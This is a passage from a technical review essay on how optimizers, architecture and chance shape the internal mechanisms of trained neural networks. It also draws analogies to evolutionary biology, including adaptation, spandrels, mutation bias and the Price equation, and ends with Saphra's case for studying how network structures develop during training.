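With many inputs, this penalty can change which inputs the model uses. Suppose the coefficient of input i is a product xᵢyᵢ and all inputs are +1 or −1. Label noise then penalizes the sum of xᵢ² + yᵢ² over all inputs. Like weight decay on query and key weights, this penalty on multiplied pairs tends to shrink weak coefficients all the way to zero.

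Andriushchenko and colleagues reported in 2023 that SGD with large steps learns sparse features in ordinary networks without added label noise. They suggest that large steps keep the loss from settling near zero, so the minibatch noise persists and acts much like label noise. This explanation is a heuristic for deep networks, because the analysis behind it covers much simpler linear models.

*Stochastic collapse.* Minibatch noise can also remove parts of a network. If all the weights into and out of a ReLU unit are zero, their gradients are zero on every minibatch, so SGD can't bring the unit back unless extra noise is added. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. In 2023, Feng Chen, Kunin and colleagues showed that minibatch noise can pull a network towards such states, an effect they call stochastic collapse.

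For example, suppose a unit outputs the product xy, its weights x and y both equal a small number w, and the answers in the training data are +5 and −4, equally often. While w is near zero, a step on an example with answer t multiplies it by about 1 + ηt, where η is the step size. The average answer is 0.5, so full-batch gradient descent makes the unit grow, which lowers the loss. With η = 0.1 and one example at a time, the factors are 1.5 and 0.6. One step on each answer multiplies w by 0.9, so w typically shrinks to about half a percent of its size in 100 steps. With η = 0.01, the factors are 1.05 and 0.96. Their product is slightly above 1, so the unit grows.

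In this example, the noise removes a unit that would have reduced the training loss. Chen, Kunin and colleagues also found vanishing and duplicate neurons in trained image networks. Weight decay can also shrink a neuron's weights toward zero, so unused neurons alone aren't proof that noise removed them.

### The dispute over flatness

Many researchers have argued that flat minima generalize better because small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Large steps and small batches often reduce sharpness and improve test accuracy, so flatness is a natural explanation for the improvement.

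The model with the product xy shows a problem with this argument. The minimum at (3, 1/3) is more than four times as sharp as the one at (1, 1), but the two compute the same function and generalize equally well. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 for ReLU networks, where rescaling the weights into and out of a layer can make the sharpness almost arbitrarily large without changing the output. So ordinary sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalizes. The objection doesn't weaken the stability limit, which concerns the weights that the optimizer changes. Gradient descent with η = 0.5 can still stay at (1, 1) but not at (3, 1/3).

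Researchers have responded with measures of sharpness that don't change when the weights are rescaled. The evidence that these measures predict generalization is mixed. Matveev and colleagues cite studies in which even these measures correlated little with generalization, and cases in which sharper minima generalized better. Arora and colleagues, however, cite a large comparison in which sharpness-related measures predicted generalization well, and a training method, SAM, that improves generalization by controlling a related quantity. SAM's success supports the link between flatness and generalization, but it doesn't prove that flatness is the cause, because changing the training method can also change other properties of the network.

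Among the networks that Matveev and colleagues trained to equal loss, those with the smallest norm never had the lowest test error. In some settings, the best results came from intermediate step sizes, which minimized neither the norm nor the sharpness.

In the example with r² and s², which fit predicts best depends on the true rule, which the training data don't determine. If the true rule is 2.5p, the sharpest of the three fits in the table predicts perfectly, and the flattest is the worst. If the true rule is 5q, the order reverses. Flatness can also accompany good predictions without causing them. In some matrix problems, the flattest solutions lie close to those with the smallest nuclear norm, so they may predict well because the true matrix has low rank.

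## How much the optimizer decides, against architecture, data and chance

Matveev and colleagues gave every run the same starting weights and matched the final training loss. Few comparisons of optimizers control as much. A network trained with Adam and one trained with SGD often also differ in their random starting weights, how far training has progressed, and how well each optimizer was tuned. Any of these can change what a network does internally.

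### What a fair comparison needs

Many internal properties change as the loss falls, so after an equal number of steps, the faster optimizer may produce a different network only because it is further along in training. This problem affects *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026), which compares Muon and Adam on networks with built-in geometric symmetries that classify three-dimensional shapes. Muon's networks had higher ranks and larger curvature, but they were also more accurate, so better training could explain part of the difference. Comparing the networks at equal loss solves this, but the faster optimizer then takes fewer steps, which gives weight decay less time to act.

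Each optimizer also needs its own tuning. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that fully tuned Adam should never do worse than SGD with momentum, because Adam with a very large ε can imitate it. Adam never did worse in their experiments.

Earlier studies had found otherwise because they tuned less. Choi and colleagues reran one of Wilson and colleagues' image experiments with the original code. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, Adam again had a higher test error. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same error. For a small language model trained on *War and Peace*, SGD was slightly ahead when they tuned only the learning rate, but when they tuned everything, Adam did better than momentum, which did better than SGD.

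Tuning for accuracy can also remove the difference between optimizers that a study of mechanism is meant to examine. The best ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. On ImageNet, the best result came from NAdam, a variant of Adam, with ε = 9,475. If √v̂ lies between 0 and 10, the denominator √v̂ + ε varies by only about 0.1%, so NAdam hardly adapts its steps to individual weights. Its accuracy in this setting is weak evidence about how Adam behaves with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸.

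Two runs of the same optimizer with different random seeds end at different weights, so the distance between networks trained with different optimizers means little without a comparison to the distance between reruns. The comparison also has to cover how the networks compute their outputs, or at least how they respond to particular inputs.

### Similar error, different functions

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, come close to this standard. They trained networks to predict how much the price of an S&P 500 stock would fluctuate the next day, given its past fluctuations. They paired each of four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each of the twelve pairs, and ran each pair with 13 seeds. The test errors of most pairs were too close for a statistical test to distinguish.

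The table shows the typical distance between two networks' predictions on 564,795 new observations. The last column is the distance between Adam and Muon divided by the average distance between reruns.

| Architecture | Two Adam runs | Two Muon runs | Adam and Muon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 0.0400 | 0.0119 | 0.0539 | 2.08 |
| Convolutional | 0.0475 | 0.0364 | 0.0580 | 1.38 |
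| Recurrent (LSTM) | 0.0477 | 0.0519 | 0.0693 | 1.39 |
| Transformer | 0.0461 | 0.0505 | 0.0545 | 1.13 |

Changing the optimizer mattered about twice as much as changing the seed in the fully connected network, but barely more in the transformer.

A second experiment gave the optimizers identical starting weights and the same data in the same order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, networks trained with different optimizers differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as reruns of a single optimizer. The exception was again the transformer with Adam and Muon. Across the comparisons, predictions differed by 5–17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. The recurrent network also seemed to rely more on a band of days in the middle of its 100-day window when trained with Muon, and more on recent days when trained with Adam.

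This is good evidence that an optimizer can change the learned function while leaving test error almost the same. But each optimizer had its own learning rate and weight decay, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule. The task also gives the optimizer unusual room to affect which function is learned, because stock prices are so noisy that many functions predict them about equally well. A simple linear formula had a lower error than any of the networks.

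Language models with the same pretraining loss can also differ in how well they do on later tasks. In 2023, Hong Liu and colleagues showed this using simplified language data on which models could reach the lowest possible pretraining loss. Changing the training algorithm, enlarging the model or training for longer kept the loss at that minimum but changed performance on later tasks, so the optimizer was one influence among several. Among models with the same minimal loss, those in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less, tended to do better on the later tasks.

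Pascanu and colleagues support their general argument with small experiments on forgetting. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different fixed order. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately and ran ten seeds, using the same starting weights for all three optimizers in each seed. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot the earlier versions least, and their representations had the lowest effective rank. In a second test, a network learned the digits two at a time. It kept some accuracy on earlier pairs when trained with Shampoo, but with Adam it was accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate didn't help.

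Pascanu and colleagues argue that Shampoo's steps overshoot less and disturb the representation in fewer directions because Shampoo takes into account how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others. They offer this as an intuition and don't test it separately. The low rank is the opposite of what Ruan and colleagues found for Muon, a close relative of Shampoo, in larger networks trained on a single task. An optimizer's effect on rank therefore depends on the task and the architecture. Since Pascanu and colleagues stopped training on each version according to test error, the networks may not have had the same training loss.

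### Networks found without gradient descent

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly, instead of using gradient descent. On new images, these networks were about as accurate as networks trained with SGD, which suggests that the optimizer is not the main reason networks generalize.

Finding a network by random guessing is practical only with very few examples. If each guess had an even chance of labeling each of 16 two-class examples correctly, it would take about 65,000 guesses to find a network that fits them all. With 100 examples, it would take about 10³⁰. The result therefore applies to tiny training sets, where a network has little opportunity to learn complicated features.

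In 2021, Mingard and colleagues used an indirect method to study larger training sets. They trained many networks with SGD and its variants and recorded how often each set of answers on a small group of test images occurred. They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same answers, since nobody could draw enough random networks to measure this directly. The estimates closely matched the recorded frequencies, although the remaining differences depended on the optimizer's settings.

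In 2022, Geiping and colleagues removed minibatch noise by training modern image networks on CIFAR-10 with the full dataset at every step, and matched the accuracy of SGD. To do so, they added explicit regularization, including a penalty on the length of the gradient like the one SGD applies implicitly. Minibatch noise is therefore not necessary for good accuracy on this task. But the experiment doesn't show that the noise's effect is unimportant, because the added regularization reproduced part of it.

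In 2024, Peleg and Hein tried to separate the optimizer's influence from the architecture's by comparing random and SGD-trained networks of different sizes, using few training examples. Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD, but random networks gained nothing from extra width, so that benefit came from the optimizer. Deeper networks generalized worse whether they were random or trained, which suggests the architecture was responsible.

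### Counting weight settings

Guessing can work because some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others. Suppose a network has ten hidden units, each with five incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1.

1. A simple function needs two particular units. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to place them among the ten.
2. The other eight units must have outgoing weights of 0. Their 40 incoming weights then have no effect and can take any values, which gives 3⁴⁰ combinations.
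3. A more complex function needs three particular units. There are 720 ways to place them, but only 35 free weights, which gives 3³⁵ combinations.
4. The simple function therefore has 90 × 3⁴⁰ settings and the complex one 720 × 3³⁵, a ratio of about 30.

Counting only these settings, random guessing finds the simple function 30 times as often. If both functions fit the training data, guessing usually returns the simple one without an optimizer. In 2024, Buzaglo and colleagues proved more generally that random networks that fit the data typically generalize well if a much narrower network could have produced the labels.

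The argument is about functions, and different mechanisms can compute the same function. In the example, guessing fills the 40 free weights with random values. In a similar network with continuous weights, gradient descent could leave these weights near their starting values, and weight decay would shrink them to zero. All three networks would give the same answers, but their hidden units would clearly differ.

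The outliers that Adam produces on the coordinate axes are a sharper example. If an architecture treats all rotations of the residual stream alike, and the random weights follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, then rotated copies of a network are equally likely, so counting can't explain why the outliers lie on the axes. One could count the weight settings that produce each mechanism instead of each function, but the studies of random networks measured only answers and accuracy. They are good evidence that networks don't need SGD to generalize, but very weak evidence about which internal structures SGD, Adam or Muon produces.

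### When width and attention set the algorithm

Architecture can also change the algorithm a network learns, even when every network is perfectly accurate. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Some used the Fourier algorithm, or "Clock", which adds the angles of two points on a circle. Others used the "Pizza" algorithm, which averages the two points.

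On a clock face, the pairs 1 + 3, 0 + 4 and 7 + 9 all give 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the midpoint of 0 and 4, though the second is closer to the centre. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs that sum to 4 have their midpoints on this same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for 5 + 11 because these numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every such line.

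For a frequency k and modulus p, the Pizza gives the candidate answer c a score of

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor makes the network less certain when the two points are nearly opposite, and networks compensate by combining several frequencies. The second factor is the Clock's score. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

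To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, they varied how much it could use attention, from the same fixed attention at every position to ordinary learned attention. Weak attention led to the Pizza and strong attention to the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks required stronger attention to learn the Clock. The researchers attribute this to attention's ability to multiply two inputs, as the Clock requires, while ReLU layers can easily compute the absolute values that the Pizza needs.

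Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular representations, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Initialization could also change which algorithm a network learned. Architecture therefore strongly affects which algorithm a network is likely to learn, but chance still affects the result of a single run.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as different mechanisms depends on the level of detail. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem reconstructs a number from several remainders. For example, several numbers between 0 and 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder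 of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

A unit that computes a wave narrows the candidates in a similar way, because it is active only for answers near the wave's peak. One frequency leaves many candidates, but a few frequencies together make the right answer stand out. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus. The numbers they measured in Clock, Pizza and fully connected networks followed this pattern. The shared description is therefore more than a relabelling, because it predicts how the number of frequencies grows.

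Architecture still affects the details. Fully connected networks with one hidden layer and the standard encoding of numbers learned nearly every available frequency, as in the maximum-margin solution. Adding layers or trainable embeddings reduced the number of frequencies to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Comparisons of optimizers also depend on the level of detail considered. In Sager and colleagues' experiments, two networks used the same Fourier algorithm but spread it over very different numbers of neurons, so a researcher could describe their mechanisms as the same or different.

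### Architecture or optimizer?

Some changes can be described as changes to either the architecture or the optimizer. In the first section, writing the weight a as r² led gradient descent to a different solution. With very small steps, r changes at a rate of −2r times the slope of the loss with respect to a, so a changes at −4a times that slope. Gradient descent on a itself would follow the same path if each step were multiplied by 4a. The preference for sparse solutions can therefore be attributed to either the architecture, which writes a as r², or the optimizer, which rescales the steps.

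Pascanu and colleagues use this equivalence to reinterpret Powerpropagation, a method that raises each weight to a power so that small weights move slowly and many stay near zero. They also consider the equivalence as an objection to their own position, since changing the parameterization might achieve whatever an optimizer does. They reply that the optimizer is sometimes easier to change. Someone who fine-tunes a large pretrained model can't redesign its architecture but can choose how to train it.

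We therefore can't attribute a general percentage of a mechanism to the optimizer, but we can determine the narrower matter of what changes when we replace only the update rule.

### One picture, two kinds of network

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated and recombined the parents' networks.

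Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, converted the network that drew a skull into an equivalent layered network. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it with SGD to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. Each hidden unit also has a value for every pixel, so they could display each unit as a picture too.

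In the original network, units were symmetric from the early layers on, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the SGD network, the hidden units formed an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appeared only in the output. Changing one well-chosen weight in the original made the skull wink or open its mouth, while changing weights in the SGD network distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the original network's organization *unified and factored* and the SGD network's *fractured and entangled*. The difference remained when they examined combinations of units and random directions of weight change, so it didn't come only from looking at units and weights one at a time.

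These differences can't be attributed to SGD alone, because the two procedures differed in almost every respect.

| | Picbreeder | SGD copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | no fixed target | reproduce a finished picture |
| Wiring | grows from small networks | fixed in advance |
| What decides success | people's choices | error in the colours |
| Change of weights | mutation and recombination | gradient steps |

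Human choice may be especially important. People kept breeding from networks whose mutated offspring looked interesting, so they indirectly selected for weights that change a picture in meaningful ways, which is the property the comparison tests. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to produce fractured networks too, especially with a single fixed objective.

Later work varied some of these factors separately. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved wiring, drew new weights and trained them with Adam. With suitable settings, some hidden units became symmetric, but the network never became as well organized as the original. They also scored networks by the share of weights they could disturb while a vision-language model still recognized the picture. The score peaked at a different depth for each picture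 and fell sharply in shallower and deeper networks. Networks trained with Muon scored higher than those trained with Adam but also reached a lower training loss, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the update rule from that of a better fit.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead. While one network learned to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, a second was trained to compress the activity of the first network's hidden units into a few numbers. The loss penalized the first network for activity that the second couldn't reconstruct. The architecture and optimizer (Adam) stayed the same, and the penalty produced more symmetric hidden units. The result varied with the random seed, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Even so, gradient-based training can produce much more regular internal representations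 when the loss rewards them.

The internal differences affect how much the networks forget when training continues. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) trained networks on only part of a picture, for example to open and close the skull's mouth, and measured how much the rest changed for the worse. Over 30 cycles, the Picbreeder networks kept the rest of the picture largely intact, while the networks first trained with gradient descent degraded, even though the researchers had searched over depth, width, activation function and optimizer to find the gradient-trained networks that forgot least. When the new target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, all the networks forgot a great deal.

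Two controls link the Picbreeder networks' lower forgetting to their internal representations. Adding spare units to these networks left the starting picture unchanged but increased forgetting. In the other control, Lehman and Stanley trained new networks by gradient descent with an extra loss that made distances between their internal representations match those in a Picbreeder network. The new networks forgot less than networks trained by gradient descent without that loss, so the loss accounts for the improvement, but they still forgot more than the Picbreeder networks.

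## Adaptation, by-product and biased variation in biology

The two networks in the Picbreeder comparison draw the same skull, so picture quality can't explain why their hidden units differ. Biologists face a similar problem when they ask why an organism has a trait, because a trait can be useful today without having spread for that reason. Some researchers now apply the distinctions biologists draw in such cases to neural networks.

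### Adaptation is a claim about the past

When biologists explain a trait's origin by calling it an *adaptation*, they mean that it spread because of what it did for survival or reproduction. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) gives a more exact definition, in which a trait is an adaptation for a task if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it caused organisms to perform that task. The definition doesn't require the trait to be useful now, so a trait can remain an adaptation after it has lost its use. A trait that spread for some other reason can also be useful now without being an adaptation for that use.

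For example, in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) think the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* probably shrank as a side effect of its head and hind legs growing larger. A museum label suggested that the animal used them to help itself up from the ground. Perhaps it did, but its ancestors had longer front legs, so a use for short ones doesn't explain why they shrank. Biologists can test for such a side effect by measuring how body parts scale with one another in related animals.

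Their name for such side effects comes from St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where the central dome rests on four round arches. Putting a dome on such arches unavoidably creates a tapering triangular space, called a *spandrel*, wherever two arches meet. Each spandrel in the cathedral contains a mosaic that fits so well that a visitor might think the builders made the space for it. In biology, a spandrel is a trait that arises as a by-product of other traits, even if it later acquires a use.

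Gould and Lewontin mainly objected that biologists accepted adaptive explanations just because they were plausible. In one study, David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked the model and their own mates less each time. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity most when it could still cost them offspring. But the males might have learned that the model was harmless. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that Barash could have tested this by showing the model to males for the first time after laying, but hadn't.

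### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts outbreed animals without them, both pumping and thumping become more common. Sober describes this as selection *of* both traits but selection *for* pumping only, because only pumping causes the animals to leave more offspring.

Traits can be tied together in other ways. One gene can affect two traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. Offspring also tend to inherit neighbouring genes together, so a neutral or harmful gene can spread by *hitchhiking* with a useful neighbour.

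The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that natural selection has no mind and so can't distinguish two traits that always occur together. Sober agrees that neither trait can then spread without the other. But perhaps only one of them causes the spread, and researchers can find out which by experiment. They could muffle the heart's noise while letting it pump, or stop the pumping while keeping the noise. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both. These experiments only show which trait matters now, so a claim about an adaptation also needs evidence that the trait had the same effect in the past.

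By-product explanations need evidence too. *Adaptationism, exaptationism, and evolutionary behavioral science* argues that researchers must consider, test and reject adaptive explanations of a trait before calling it a spandrel. The same applies to an *exaptation*, a trait that evolved for one reason and later took on another use. This requirement is fair, because a by-product story can be as easy to invent as an adaptive one, but it doesn't justify assuming adaptation when nobody has run the tests.

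### The more frequent mutation can beat the fitter one

Two other processes can push evolution in a definite direction even though the variant they favour is no fitter than its rival. One is *bias in the introduction of variation*, or arrival bias, which Yampolsky and Stoltzfus modelled in 2001. In *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, Stoltzfus (2018) explains the model with a population in which two beneficial mutations are possible but neither is present at the start. One arises more often and raises fitness by 1%, while the other is rarer but raises it by 2%.

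Even a beneficial new mutation usually dies out by chance. The probability that it spreads through the whole population is about twice its fitness advantage. The table assumes 1,000 individuals with two copies of each gene, a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000 per copy for the common mutation, and a rate 16 times lower for the rare one.

| | Common mutation | Rare mutation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness advantage | 1% | 2% |
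| Arises about once every | 50 generations | 800 generations |
| Chance that a new copy takes over | 2% | 4% |
| A successful copy arises about once every | 2,500 generations | 20,000 generations |

The common mutation therefore wins about eight times as often as the rarer, fitter one. In general, the odds of the common mutation winning are B/K, where it arises B times as often as the rare one and the rare one's advantage is K times as large.

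This effect does not depend on strong mutation overpowering weak selection. Doubling both fitness advantages doubles both variants' chances of success and leaves the odds unchanged. In Stoltzfus's simulations, varying the strength of selection 200-fold had no effect on the odds, and lower mutation rates brought the results closer to B/K. When mutations are rare, one variant usually takes over before the other can compete with it.

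The effect disappears if both variants are already present. When Stoltzfus started each at a frequency of 0.5%, the fitter one nearly always won, however large the mutation bias. He compares the two situations to restaurants. At a buffet, a customer who prefers tuna takes tuna, no matter how much salmon there is. At a sushi conveyor that carries five plates of salmon for each plate of tuna, the same customer may eat more salmon, because they can only take or leave each plate as it passes.

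Arrival bias can occur even when mutation rates are equal. The DNA triplet ATG codes for the amino acid methionine. Three single-letter changes turn it into a triplet for isoleucine, two into a triplet for leucine, and one into a triplet for valine. If every letter change is equally likely, isoleucine arises three times as often as valine. The argument about random networks was similar, since far more weight settings produced some functions than others.

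There is good evidence for the effect in molecules. In *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017) collected protein changes that were probably adaptive and had evolved more than once, in nature or in the laboratory. *Transitions*, which swap A with G or C with T, arise by mutation more often than other single-letter changes. They were also much more common among these adaptive changes than they would be if mutation bias had no influence. In an earlier experiment that Stoltzfus describes, viruses adapted in the presence of a chemical that mainly causes one type of mutation. All 11 new stop signals that evolved within their genes came from that type.

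### Gene conversion that favours G and C

The other process, *GC-biased gene conversion*, acts on variants that are already present. It happens when cells form sperm or eggs:

1. The cell breaks its DNA in places and repairs the breaks, using the matching chromosome from the other parent as a template.
2. During the repair, a strand from one chromosome can pair with a strand from the other. G normally pairs with C, and A with T. If the two chromosomes differ at a site, the letters don't match, and a G may sit opposite a T, for example.
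3. The cell corrects the mismatch by replacing one of the letters, which removes one of the two variants.
4. If the repair keeps G or C more often than A or T, more than half of the sperm or eggs end up with the G or C variant.

Ho and Hurst (2022), in *Unusual mammalian usage of TGA stop codons*, report that repair favours G or C in 67.6% of such mismatches at human non-crossover events, in which one chromosome copies a short stretch from the other without a larger exchange. Schweiger, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Long-read sequencing reveals pre-meiotic gene conversion in sperm*, found 60.7% in sperm overall, but 65.7% at the sites where cells normally break their DNA to form sperm. They think the overall figure is lower because some conversions happen earlier, through a kind of repair that lacks this bias. In yeast, the share is 50.03%, indistinguishable from an even split.

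A variant that benefits from this bias becomes more common, as it would if it helped its carriers, and it can spread even when it harms them. Ho and Hurst looked for such a case in stop codons, the triplets that mark the end of a protein's instructions. Cells stop more reliably at TAA than at TGA, so TAA should usually be better. Yet mammals often have TGA and tend to keep it over evolutionary time, which biologists would normally take as a sign that selection preserves it.

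The pattern fits gene conversion better. TGA is more common where recombination is frequent, and similar trends appear in stretches of DNA where the triplet doesn't end a protein. Heavily used genes, where errors should do the most harm, have TAA more often than other genes do. Romiguier and Roux (2017), in *Analytical Biases Associated with GC-Content in Molecular Evolution*, recommend a similar check on apparent cases of adaptation. If neighbouring non-coding DNA has also shifted towards G and C, biased repair is a likely explanation.

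### Two ways for an average to change

The *Price equation* separates selection from biased transmission. Suppose each parent has a trait value z and a relative fitness w, which is its number of offspring divided by the average number. Let Δz be the difference between the average value that a parent passes on and the parent's own value. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the change in the population average as

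Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is positive if parents with higher values of z leave more offspring. The transmission term, E(wΔz), is the average change in z from parent to offspring, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring. The equation follows from the definition of an average. The offspring average is the average of w(z + Δz), and subtracting the parental average of z leaves the two terms, because w averages 1.

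For example, suppose half of the gene copies at some site are G and half are A. A quarter of people then have two Gs, half have one and a quarter have none. Let z be the share of a person's two copies that are G. In the table, "biased" means that people with one G pass it on 51% of the time.

| Fitness with two, one and no Gs | Transmission | Selection term | Transmission term | Change in the share of G |
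| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.02, 1, 0.98 | fair | +0.005 | 0 | +0.005 |
| 1, 1, 1 | biased | 0 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| 0.99, 1, 1.01 | biased | −0.0025 | +0.005 | +0.0025 |

The frequency of G increases equally in the first two rows, so frequency alone does not distinguish them. In the third, G spreads even though it reduces fitness. The 51% is an exaggeration. *The impact of poly-A microsatellite heterologies in meiotic recombination* measured a share of 50.013% at one human site where recombination is frequent. Still, a small bias can add up over many generations.

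The equation is less helpful for arrival bias. A new mutation enters through the transmission term as a single copy, but if it then spreads because it is beneficial, the increase is counted in the selection term. When the equation is applied to each generation, almost all of the common mutation's rise would therefore appear in the selection term, and the result would not show that the mutation won because it arrived first.

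### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Gradient descent trains a single network, which has no competitors or offspring. A population of one has no variation, so the covariance term in the Price equation is zero and every change in the weights falls under the transmission term. Under a literal reading of the equation, ordinary training therefore involves no selection.

Frank nevertheless extends it to single networks. He considers a population whose members become ever more alike, then replaces its covariances with other measures of how far each weight can move. An update takes the form

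Δθ = Mf + b + ξ,

where θ stands for the weights, f is the push towards better performance, M rescales that push, b includes momentum and ξ is noise. Natural selection, SGD and Adam all fit. But Frank presents the formula as a way of dividing up change and explicitly not as an empirical hypothesis, so the fact that Adam fits it isn't evidence that Adam works by selection.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) prove a more specific connection in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. They change all the weights of one network by small random amounts. They keep the change if the loss doesn't rise, and keep it with probability exp(−βδ) if the loss rises by δ, where β sets how strict the test is.

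With one weight, the calculation is short. Suppose the loss has a positive slope g, and a mutation adds or subtracts σ with equal probability. The procedure always keeps the downward change. It keeps the upward one with probability of about 1 − βσg, since the loss rises by σg. The average change is therefore

−½σ + ½σ(1 − βσg) = −½βσ²g,

which is a step of gradient descent with step size βσ²/2. Whitelam and colleagues prove this for any number of weights, and in simulations the match also held for mutations of finite size.

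The result requires mutations to be very small, independent across weights, and of the same average size for every weight. If some weights mutate more than others, the same calculation gives each weight its own step size. Biased variation would then act somewhat like optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight. The result also depends on the acceptance rule, because if the procedure rejects every increase in the loss, the average step has the same length however steep the slope.

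There are several reasons not to read too much into this match:

- It holds for the average over many runs. In a single step, the random part is much larger than the average movement when mutations are small enough for the proof to apply.
- The noise is different. Mutations change each weight independently, whereas a minibatch can push many weights together. Minibatch noise also disappears when the network fits every example exactly, but mutations continue.
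- A mutation has to pass a test before the network keeps it. Gradient descent takes its step even if the loss rises.
- Real populations also recombine genes, and an organism's fitness can depend on its competitors. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated evolutionary algorithms don't correspond to simple gradient descent.

So the mathematics doesn't justify carrying over results such as the B/K rule, which depends on rare variants that arrive one at a time. Sober's distinction is easier to carry over because it concerns causes. Even if nothing reproduces, a researcher can ask whether a structure grew because it lowered the loss or because it accompanied something else that lowered it.

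### Studying how a network got its structure

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, has argued for this historical approach since at least 2023, when she published *Interpretability Creationism* in The Gradient. The title is her name for methods that examine the finished network and ignore how it developed. She argues that such methods can produce "just-so stories", which explain a structure by a purpose it may never have had.

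Saphra suggests several alternative explanations, drawn from biology, for why a network has a particular structure. The structure may be *vestigial*, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training and later lost its function. It may be a side effect that never had a function. It may also exist because a later structure could not develop without it, as a complex eye could not develop without an earlier ability to sense light.

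She gives an example from her own work, in which she and her colleagues trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that they fell into clusters that generalized differently. The clusters could have been distinct end points, or one might have been an earlier stage that slower runs had not yet left. The researchers couldn't tell which from the finished models, so they examined copies saved at different points in training. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, although some others moved to the better cluster.

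Saphra doesn't claim that SGD is literally evolution. She also accepts that some claims about finished networks can be justified without looking at their training history, and that observing training doesn't establish causes without experiments.

In Quanta Magazine's 2025 article *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapted a line by the biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". Her main example came from image classifiers, where selective neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look essential.

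Saphra also explained why it isn't enough to switch off a neuron in the finished network. If performance collapses, the neuron may have been doing the job the researcher had in mind, or it may just interact strongly with many other parts. Removing a structure measures how much the finished network depends on it. If researchers instead prevent the structure from forming, the rest of the network can develop without it, which shows whether training needed it, but neither test alone shows why the structure formed.

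*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Saphra co-wrote, extends the argument to AI research as a whole. It cites evidence that selective neurons are a remnant of early training. It also describes an experiment on language models that suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax and soon afterwards improve at grammar. Researchers changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it led to the improvement. This is stronger evidence of causation than the order of events alone.

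Biderman and colleagues want a theory that lets researchers predict a network's properties before training ends, intervene while the network is still learning, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. They acknowledge the objections that engineering already works well without such a theory and that training may be too complex or random for one. They reply that even partial regularities have proved useful, such as the scaling laws that predict a model's loss from its size and computing budget. Researchers have also extended such predictions to some benchmarks, but properties such as bias and robustness remain hard to predict.

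## Adaptive, incidental or a third category

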